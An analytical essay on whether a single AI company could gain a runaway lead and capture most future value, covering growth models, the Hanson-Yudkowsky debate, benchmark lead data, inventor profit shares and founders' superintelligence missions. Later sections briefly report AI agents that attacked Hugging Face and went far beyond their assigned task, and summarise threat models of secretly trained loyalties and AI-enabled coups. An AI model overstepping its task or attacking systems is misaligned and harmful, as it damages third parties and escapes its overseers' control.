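OpenAI designed its profit cap for a success so large that one group of investors could end up owning far too much. Whether any company could succeed on that scale depends on whether it could get ahead of its rivals and keep or widen its lead. It would also have to be able to charge for most of what its system creates, and to prevent governments and rivals from taking the proceeds.

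These premises are linked, because a company with an overwhelming lead could charge more and would be harder to tax or copy. Much therefore depends on how a lead changes over time.

### When a lead grows

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and one company is *m* months ahead of its rival. Its systems are then 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable. If both companies keep up the pace, this ratio stays constant however fast they grow, because both multiply their capability by the same amount over any period. For example, a four-month lead with a four-month doubling time gives a ratio of 2, and the ratio is still 2 ten years later.

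The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's widens only if the rate of improvement rises more than in proportion to capability. A simple example is d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where a system twice as capable improves four times as fast. Starting from *x*₀, its capability at time *t* is *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*). A leader that starts at 1 reaches 10 at *t* = 0.9, while a follower that starts at 0.5 reaches only 0.91, so the ratio grows from 2 to 11. The formula gives the leader infinite capability at *t* = 1, so it must become unrealistic before then.

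The table gives the ratio of leader to follower under three growth rules, always starting from 2.

| Growth rule | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d*x*/d*t* = √*x* (progress gets harder) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x* (exponential) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d*x*/d*t* = *x*² (runaway) | 2 | 3 | 11 | 101 |

Under every rule, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader because both travel the same path. The lead measured in months therefore never changes, even in the runaway case, but the distance the leader covers in those months does. So a steady lag of a few months is compatible with all three rows of the table.

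The capture claim depends on the feedback loop in Good's argument, in which machines improve machines at an ever-increasing rate. Without that loop, a company four months ahead stays about twice as capable as its rival. That lead could make a superb business, but it would fall far short of capturing all future value.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the company that keeps its tools

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange.

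Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and go on improving the tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson granted that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, but asked what would convince an investor that the chance was even that high.

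Yudkowsky replied that he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool would act differently. OpenAI partly met this test in 2019, when it offered investors a multiple of their money but also warned them that money might not mean much after AGI.

Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But it had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, by the time it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.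 In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly describes intelligence as having many tools, none of them fully general.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had left the most important part, the human brain, unchanged. Cats did not redesign the evolutionary process that produced them, and scientists have produced a great deal of science without yet rebuilding their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such fixed part. He expected its progress to be "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)", where "foom" means sudden, runaway improvement.

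To explain the idea, Yudkowsky imagined a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance someone has already pushed it. That distance grows exponentially, which on its own would only preserve a lead. His argument requires more than this, and he wanted to feed human science, a process that was already accelerating, back into itself.

An obvious objection is that each further improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the line that led to humans and hadn't needed exponentially more time for each step. This is evidence about improvements up to human intelligence, but improvements beyond it could be harder. He said such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

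Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their debate's reputation suggests. Hanson listed what affects how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens if past wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if information leaks, if firms share technical standards, or if they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. They disagreed about whether this feedback would widen the gap faster than leaks would narrow it.

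Poorer countries often grow faster than richer ones because they can import what others have discovered. Without this leakage, the country that knows most might keep extending its lead, since knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. Civilisations that had little contact with each other did end up with very different levels of knowledge. An AI company can keep secrets better than a country can, but its employees change jobs and its customers see what its products do.

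*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a scenario Hanson doubted, in which a small team with tiny resources on a global scale finds one big innovation in software design, improves very quickly from there, and wins. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges both men's predictions by what they said in the 2008 debate and its sequels, since a fixed text makes it harder to cherry-pick. Hanson is ahead so far on the question of a small team, because today's leaders spend billions and all build on a published design, the transformer. His view that intelligence needs many specialised tools has fared less well, because a single language model can now write code, prove theorems and translate.

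### How long anyone stays in front

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Decoder reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

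The seven-week figure is for individual models, so a company that replaces its own leading model with a better one may stay ahead for longer. Still, this falls short of the unbeatable lead that Anthropic's 2023 investor deck predicted.

Companies that give their models away aren't far behind either. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four or more than 14.

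With a four-month doubling time, a seven-week lead is a ratio of about 1.3, a four-month lead is 2 and a seven-month lead is 3.4. These ratios depend heavily on the scale used. If capability were the exponential of the index, a definition some economists use, an 8-point gap would be a ratio of almost 3,000. Nobody knows which scale is closer to what customers would pay for. A lead can also be uneven. When GPT-6 Astra took first place in September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* noted that it was ahead on mathematics but not on software engineering.

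A more serious weakness of public rankings as evidence against capture is that they cover only the models outsiders can test. UberTool planned to keep its best tools inside the company. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it hadn't released, so the rankings already miss some of OpenAI's capability. A company could be six months ahead internally while appearing to swap places with its rivals every few weeks.

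### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Leads measured in months can't show whether a runaway is coming, so it is better to look at the feedback directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out how strong that feedback would have to be for a runaway to happen. On their account, Good's explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

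They ask what happens to progress if people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI's underlying methods raises the amount of further improvement by less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls towards zero. At exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and above 1 per cent, the growth rate keeps rising. The table of growth rules shows these three cases with exponents of ½, 1 and 2.

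Their estimate has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency means getting the same capability from less computing power. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that a given percentage increase in effort raises efficiency by about the same percentage in the long run.
2. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds some 6.5 points to the ECI.
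3. To close the loop, those 6.5 points have to increase research effort as much as the original improvement required. Each point must therefore add 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. On this estimate, Anthropic would be in a self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

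The threshold could be lower than 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold each year. If research effort still only tripled, the return on effort would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 already estimated. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A reasonable best guess is that the loop can't sustain itself yet, but the data can't rule out that it is already close.

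A company might not notice when improvements to its AI begin to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, which for a disease is the number of people each patient infects. When the number is above 1, improvements to AI amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's model, a system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid while the number stays below 1.

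Even a real acceleration might benefit the company behind it less than the table implies. AI might speed up only part of the work of building a model, and the remaining work would then limit overall progress, as clinical trials do in drug development. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a growth spurt and think spurts are likely.

Better methods may also be useless without more chips. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the computing power used in training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, even a company with the best methods would gain nothing from further discoveries until it bought more chips.

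The acceleration could also be narrow. Work in software and mathematics is easy to check, so AI might improve very quickly there without getting much better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. A company with such an AI would have extraordinary research ability but would still find it hard to charge for most of what the world produces.

A company's lead can also grow without a highly intelligent machine, because a better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside AI companies. It helps the leader less than one might expect, because laboratories still cover most of their spending with investors' money. A laboratory that has fallen behind can keep up as long as investors are willing to fund it.

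### What inventors usually keep

Even a company with a lasting lead might not capture most of the value it created, because that would depend on the prices it could charge. People who invent useful things have mostly kept very little of the value. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated that American businesses had kept only a minuscule fraction of the benefit from new technology as extra profit. An earlier version, covering 1948 to 2001, put the share at about 2.2 per cent. Most of the rest reached consumers through lower prices.

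A small calculation shows why the share can be so low. Suppose an invention is worth the same amount every year for ever. The inventor keeps a fraction *a* of that value at first, but imitators wear the fraction down at a rate λ per year. If *r* is the rate at which investors discount future money, the inventor's share of the total is

*a* × *r*/(*r* + λ).

An inventor whose share of an invention's value starts at half and shrinks at 20 per cent a year keeps 10 per cent of the total value at a 5 per cent discount rate. If an AI company could charge the full value of each improvement but its advantage lasted only four months on average, λ would be 3 and the company would keep 1.6 per cent. It could go on making improvements, but the same calculation would apply to each one.

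Open-weight models limit prices even before anyone matches the best model. Suppose a job is worth $100 to a customer if the best model does it and $90 if a free open-weight model does, and the free model costs $2 to run. The free model leaves the customer $88 better off, so the owner of the best model can charge at most $12. This limit is weaker when customers compete with each other. A trading firm or an army may pay a great deal for a system only slightly better than its opponent's.

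Prices have fallen quickly. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI drops about tenfold every year. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, reasons that if the top model's edge over the others has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He also attributes to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, the claim that the money will go to those who build systems that make good use of a customer's own data.

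Even so, revenue has grown very quickly. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Together, these figures equal little more than 0.1 per cent of world output.

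Cunningham and colleagues think such revenue is probably only a small share of the value AI creates. They cite experiments in which people wanted far more money to give up chatbots than the companies earn from providing them. They also cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

The two companies' small share of the economy today is weak evidence about their share in the 2030s. Laboratory revenue has been roughly tripling each year. Six more years of that would take the two companies' combined revenue from $135 billion to about $98 trillion, close to the world's current annual output. Growth would have to slow before then.

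Nordhaus's average also includes inventors who sold their inventions or lost control of them, but UberTool didn't intend to sell its own. A company that kept its AI private and used it to design drugs, write software and trade shares would have no direct imitators until someone else built a similar system. It would still need laboratories, licences and customers in each industry, and it would have to keep its lead long enough to get them.

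Fast imitation could even slow progress. On the view associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, a firm needs a temporary monopoly to recover the cost of an innovation, so innovations can't follow one another too closely. A participant in Epoch AI's discussion of the economics of AI raises this as a limit on how fast automated research could drive growth. If it applies to AI companies, investors will eventually want them to either stay ahead of imitators for longer or spend less.

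### Suppliers and governments

Even a company that charges high prices may have to share the proceeds. Hanson observed that when firms depend on each other's products, a winner's suppliers gain too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that five of the largest data centre operators own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A laboratory that must rent machines from one of them is poorly placed to keep all the proceeds. The same concentration also supports a different form of the capture claim, because a supplier could end up with more of the value than the company that makes the model.

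Governments can tax profits, break up monopolies, restrict exports or refuse permission to build. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also think recent White House reactions to Anthropic's Mythos model are a reason to take political limits more seriously, because the same administration had earlier favoured leaving the industry alone.

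How well such limits would work depends on how fast AI improves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if AI improves gradually, ordinary political and economic competition decides most of the outcome, and no single actor is in control. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law can manage in that case, but it would be far too slow if the leader went from ordinary to overwhelming in two months.

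### The case for concentration

People who worry about concentrated power mostly accept that today's market is competitive, but they argue that AI could remove the conditions that competition depends on. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has developed this argument furthest.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, argues that if AI and robots make economic growth faster than exponential, the first country to achieve this could come to produce nearly everything without attacking anyone. Under exponential growth, the richest country would keep roughly its present share of world output. Other countries may not be able to catch up by copying. If the leader's machines do research at 100 times human speed, they complete 50 years' worth of human research in the six months it takes a rival to reverse-engineer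 a product. A rival with slightly weaker AI could copy much faster than that, so the argument is strongest against countries with no comparable system.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about power inside a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. AI systems could do that work instead. A leader might make them openly loyal to himself, or someone at the company that builds them might secretly train such a loyalty into them. A small group might also have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

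This argument doesn't depend on the company charging customers, so Nordhaus's estimate doesn't rebut it. But it is a poor reason to buy shares, because people who could use AI to escape the courts would no longer have to pay their investors.

Cunningham and colleagues share part of the worry, although they don't think the feedback is self-sustaining yet. They write that companies with "relatively small gaps in technical skill" could end up with large gaps in what their systems can do. They add that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions.

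Some evidence would make concentration seem much more likely. The most direct would be a rise in the research gain from each ECI point to 15 per cent or more, measured by experiments inside a laboratory rather than by asking staff. Another would be the leader's gap over its followers continuing to grow in index points while staying the same in months. This would suggest that progress was accelerating, which a ranking of companies would not show.

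The companies' behaviour would also be informative. A laboratory that expected to sell AI as an ordinary product would release its best models as soon as it safely could, while one that expected to capture most of the value would have reason to hold them back, use its chips for its own research and start competing with its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work in 2026 and gave safety as the reason, but an outsider couldn't tell from release dates alone whether a company was being cautious or was an UberTool.

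## Superintelligence as a company mission since 2023

DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build machines with human-level intelligence. Since 2023, founders have increasingly named superintelligence as their companies' purpose. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, for a "glorious future", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI are now looking toward artificial superintelligence*. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI "vastly smarter than humans". This definition is close to Good's description of an ultraintelligent machine.

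The companies use this word for quite different promises, and only some of them make the promise depend on controlling the machine.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). This mission narrows the everything-else claim to pure science and doesn't mention disease or poverty. Two days later, Musk said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) covered the discussion. *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) contrasted the launch with his old warning. Musk had made the same move in 2015, when he went from warning about AI to funding a laboratory.

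Hawley reports in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* that Musk planned to make the AI safe by making it "maximally curious" and truth-seeking. He reasoned that a machine that wanted to understand the universe would keep people around because a universe with people in it is more interesting. But a machine could find people interesting without caring about them, just as biologists find mice interesting and still harm them in experiments. I. J. Good wanted a machine that would help people control it, and curiosity gives people no way to correct a machine that turns out badly.

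Sutskever, who had once told Musk that OpenAI needed an overwhelming hardware advantage, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Constellation Research, *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches*, 2024). On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product". It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead".

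Safe Superintelligence (SSI) puts control at the centre of its mission, but it doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether safety was ahead of capabilities. Researchers have no common scale for comparing them. SSI also doesn't commit on its website to stopping if safety falls behind.

According to i-SCOOP, SSI has no consumer assistant, no business product and no plans to release intermediate models. This frees its researchers from the pressure to ship products, but investors can't make money until SSI builds a superintelligence or somebody buys the company. Meta tried to buy it and failed, and Gross then left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory in July 2025.

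SSI doesn't claim it will capture all future value, but its plan is the closest of any to that of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, which kept its best tools to itself until it was ready to use them. SSI says its reason is safety. Outsiders can't check how well its work matches that reason because it has no products to examine.

### Altman's two essays

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (reported in Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). The forecast is less precise than it sounds, since two thousand days from then is March 2030 and four thousand is September 2035. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) wrote that AI could bring shared prosperity if people make computing cheap and spread the benefits widely.

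Altman had made a version of the build-first claim two months earlier. In a Washington Post article, he argued that "democratic AI" had to prevail over "authoritarian AI", Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). In 2015 he had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and by 2024 he was making the same argument about countries.

Altman gave a fuller account in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. He wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, "we can theoretically have anything else", and added good governance as a requirement in brackets. DeepMind's slogan mentions neither energy nor governance, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change could be classed as governance.

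Altman expected the singularity to feel manageable. He thought people would soon take each new wonder for granted, and that progress would look vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but would follow one smooth curve. This is a fair description of exponential growth at a fixed rate, in which no moment stands out. But he also suggested that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the normal pace. If the pace rose that much, the growth rate would be rising too, and people would surely notice.

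The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default outcome was clearly not fine. That is a fair criticism of the tone of Altman's essay, though Altman did propose solving the alignment problem first, so that people could "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what humanity really wants in the long term. The world would only then work on making superintelligence cheaper and spreading it widely, so that no person, company or country held too much of it.

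This is a stronger requirement than Good's, since a machine can be docile without understanding what humanity wants. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of releasing each new model so that society can adapt to it. Altman could reply that today's models aren't superintelligent, so the second step hasn't begun. That reply became harder to make in July 2026, when he told the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

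*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed with Altman. Jackson pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. Vinge used "singularity" to mean something far more disruptive. If a singularity can arrive while daily life feels normal, it is hard to say what evidence would show that it hasn't arrived.

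### Amodei's good outcome and how to reach it

Amodei avoided the word "superintelligence" in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", preferring "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. The earlier essay therefore assumed that AI was under control, and the later one was about how to achieve that control.

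Amodei has consistently wanted democracies to lead. In his 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of them gain an advantage in powerful AI and use it to bring other countries in. In January 2026, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objected that this amounted to committing to race because others would go ahead anyway. Amodei could answer that a democracy with a secure lead can slow down, but that holds only if its rivals cannot close the gap.

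### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Meta and Microsoft each added an adjective to "superintelligence" in 2025. In a July letter, "Personal Superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to give everyone a superintelligence to pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave people to live on handouts from its output. He said the rest of the decade would probably decide which version prevailed, which gave Meta a reason to hurry. He promised to be rigorous about safety and careful about which models to release openly, but he didn't make either a condition for going ahead.

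A personal system may not serve the interests of the person using it. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and an assistant with information about someone's goals would also be very good at selling things to them. In "The Gentle Singularity", published seven weeks before Zuckerberg's letter, Altman called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because they exploit short-term preferences to keep people scrolling.

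Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Microsoft, published "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" in November 2025. He wanted very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, with limits on their autonomy and people in control. He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI. If a system with fewer limits is more useful, as Vinge expected, a company that keeps the limits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suleyman's version accepts this risk, which most of the others ignore.

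| Date | Source | Wording | Everything-else claim | Build-first claim | Capture claim | Condition about control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | xAI | "understand the true nature of the universe" | Science only | No | No | No, but hopes curiosity will make AI safe |
| June 2024 | SSI | "one goal and one product" | No | No | No | Yes, safety must stay ahead |
| September 2024 | Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | "a few thousand days" | Yes | No | No | No, the condition is broad distribution |
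| October 2024 | Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | "powerful AI" | Yes, with limits | For democracies | No | Assumes success |
| June 2025 | Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" | "superintelligence research company" | Yes | No | Opposes concentration | Yes, alignment comes first |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | "personal superintelligence" | Partly | Implied | Opposes central direction | Urges caution only |
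| November 2025 | Suleyman | "humanist superintelligence" | For chosen problems | Rejects a race | No | Yes, people stay in control |

Nobody in the table says that one company should own most of the future. Even Altman's light-cone remark in 2019 was part of an explanation of why investors shouldn't have everything. But the absence of such a claim from the table is weak evidence about what the founders expect, because founders with such a plan would be very unlikely to announce it in a mission statement.

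### Altman's warnings about concentration

In February 2026 Altman told an audience in India that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away. He said that most of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres by 2028, and that democratising AI was "the only fair and safe path forward" (summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*). He added that "no AI lab, no AI system can deliver a good future on its own" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*).

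By July, Altman's warning had become sharper. In the Relentless interview, translated into Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), he named "AI authoritarianism" as one of the biggest risks. He feared that a few people or companies would decide they needed to control the world. He also said that every time people had traded freedom for security, they had lost in the long run. That claim is much too sweeping, since controls on nuclear material restrict freedom and hardly anyone wants to abolish them.

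Altman explained the connection more carefully to the podcaster David Senra in August. He said some people are so frightened of losing control of AI that they feel a need to protect the world, and are willing to give up a lot of liberty to do it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took this as a swipe at Amodei. Altman has a serious point whoever he meant, because the people most worried about a dangerous technology are often the ones who most want to control it themselves to keep it safe, as OpenAI's founders did.

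In October the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) published *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, a conversation between Altman and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Altman said his field hadn't done a great job of explaining why AI's possible benefits were worth the risk. He said people hear about a new industrial revolution and picture having no job and no control over their lives.

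Altman made his clearest case for having several superintelligences in an interview with the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani, reported in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He described two extreme ways for things to go wrong, which he called caricatures. In one, people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. In the other, one person, company or country gains too much power over everyone else, which he thought would be unstable. He concluded that the world is much better off with several competing AI efforts that take somewhat different approaches.

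Competition helps much more against concentrated power than against loss of control. Suppose each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, independently of the others. With *n* laboratories, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If power is shared equally, each laboratory holds 1/*n* of it.

| Laboratories | Share of power each holds | Chance that at least one loses control |
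|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 6 | 17% | 26% |

The second laboratory does a great deal to prevent a monopoly, while the sixth does very little but adds almost as much risk of an accident. The 5 per cent figure is invented. The combined risk could be lower than the table suggests, because laboratories that use similar methods may fail in similar ways, or higher, because racing could make each laboratory less careful.

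The danger of having more laboratories then depends on whether one accident is enough to cause a catastrophe. Altman argued in 2015 that many AIs could together contain a bad one. If he is right, more laboratories also provide more protection. People stopped the Hugging Face attack, which is mildly encouraging, but the agents involved were not superintelligent.

Shamani also asked why so many of OpenAI's early leaders had left to start rivals. Altman said the stakes are so high that many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology. They think someone else's approach is bad, he said, so they can't let that person have the power. He didn't name anyone, and his description fits the founding of OpenAI as well as it fits the founding of its rivals.

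### What access gives people

In a July interview with the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy, Altman said OpenAI had no interest in swallowing every start-up or every company. He said it wanted to sell the best and cheapest intelligence and let others build on it, and he compared AI to electricity (Chinese transcript in 龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). OpenAI had by then given up the video generator Sora and the browser Atlas, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). It did so mainly to free computing power and staff for more important work, so the closures are poor evidence of restraint.

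This rejects the form of capture that UberTool planned, because OpenAI says it will supply other industries rather than take them over. But a company that sells something every industry needs can also become enormously powerful. In the same interview, Altman said he expected a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue to cover the cost of training.

Suppose OpenAI's revenue reached $3 trillion a year and it kept a tenth of that, $300 billion, as profit. If that profit were 2.2 per cent of the value its AI created, the share Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured, the AI would be creating almost $14 trillion of value a year, or roughly an eighth of present world output. Altman's figures are therefore compatible with OpenAI becoming the largest company in history while other people keep nearly all the benefit.

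Whether it stayed that way would depend on competition. Altman accepted that intelligence was becoming a commodity, and listed other things that could protect OpenAI: the scale of its computing, its place in customers' working routines, its brand and its ability to keep cutting costs. He also wanted robots to build data centres and produce power and chips. Each of these could lower prices for customers, but could also make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

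"Access" can mean several things. A person who pays for ChatGPT can use the model for as long as OpenAI allows. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without anyone's permission, and a shareholder receives part of the profits. OpenAI offers the first kind of access widely, but SiliconANGLE notes that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed. The two open-weight models it released in 2025 were smaller. Anthropic had released no open-weight models by August 2026.

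Companies have a good safety reason to keep powerful models closed, because nobody can recall a downloaded model after discovering that it helps people make weapons. Keeping models closed also protects revenue. A company may well have both reasons, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which matters more.

The benefits of access also depend on what people can do with it. Altman has promised "the best time in the world to do a startup", but Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026) observed that most people are "doers, not dreamers" and doubt they have the time or knowledge of AI to found a company. If most of the world's intellectual capacity ends up in data centres, a few companies will own it even if billions of people use it.

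Broad access doesn't contradict the capture claim. If OpenAI's rivals disappeared, everybody could still have a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI could charge much more for it. Altman's support for several competing laboratories does contradict the claim, because no single company would own all future value if it had real rivals. But OpenAI can't guarantee that its rivals will survive, and it is doing its best to beat them.

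On its page introducing AI Futures, OpenAI states the aim more precisely than Altman usually does. It compares the problem to the one that faced the framers of the American constitution, who set ambition against ambition. It rejects the most radical decentralisation imaginable and wants a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors" can dominate the rest. By this standard, competition among five or six laboratories isn't enough if together they can dominate everyone else.

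Altman also told Shamani that it had been a mistake not to take shares in OpenAI, because it confused people about why he was running the company. People who worry about power rather than money have less reason to care whether he owns shares, because a chief executive decides what to release and whom to serve either way.

### Slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless. Anthropic had tried to compete on safety and start a "race to the top". He now thought that companies also had to improve their models more slowly.

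His reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of that kind might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes the argument in detail.

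Under the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with roughly the access of an employee. They would check both the finished models and how the company trains them, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei admits that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Altman had raised the same problem in July, telling O'Shaughnessy that AI development might have to slow down but that this mustn't look like collusion between the leading laboratories.

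The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, where democracies can verify that the other side keeps its word. Meanwhile, Amodei would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China to keep it from taking the lead during a slowdown. Those restrictions might allow time for an agreement, but they also give China less reason to trust the countries proposing one.

Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If those levels are two years away at the present pace, gaining one year means progress at two-thirds of today's speed, and gaining two means half. The extra time helps only if safety research keeps its pace, which is possible if people and computers move from capabilities work to safety work.

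Amodei also knows the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On the person-affecting view, which puts people now living first, such deaths are a strong reason for haste. Amodei still favours a slower pace, so he must think that the reduction in risk justifies waiting longer for cures.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible public share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion. A company about to sell shares has an interest in faster progress. It may also benefit from a slowdown that applies equally to its rivals, so the financial motive doesn't show whether Amodei was sincere.

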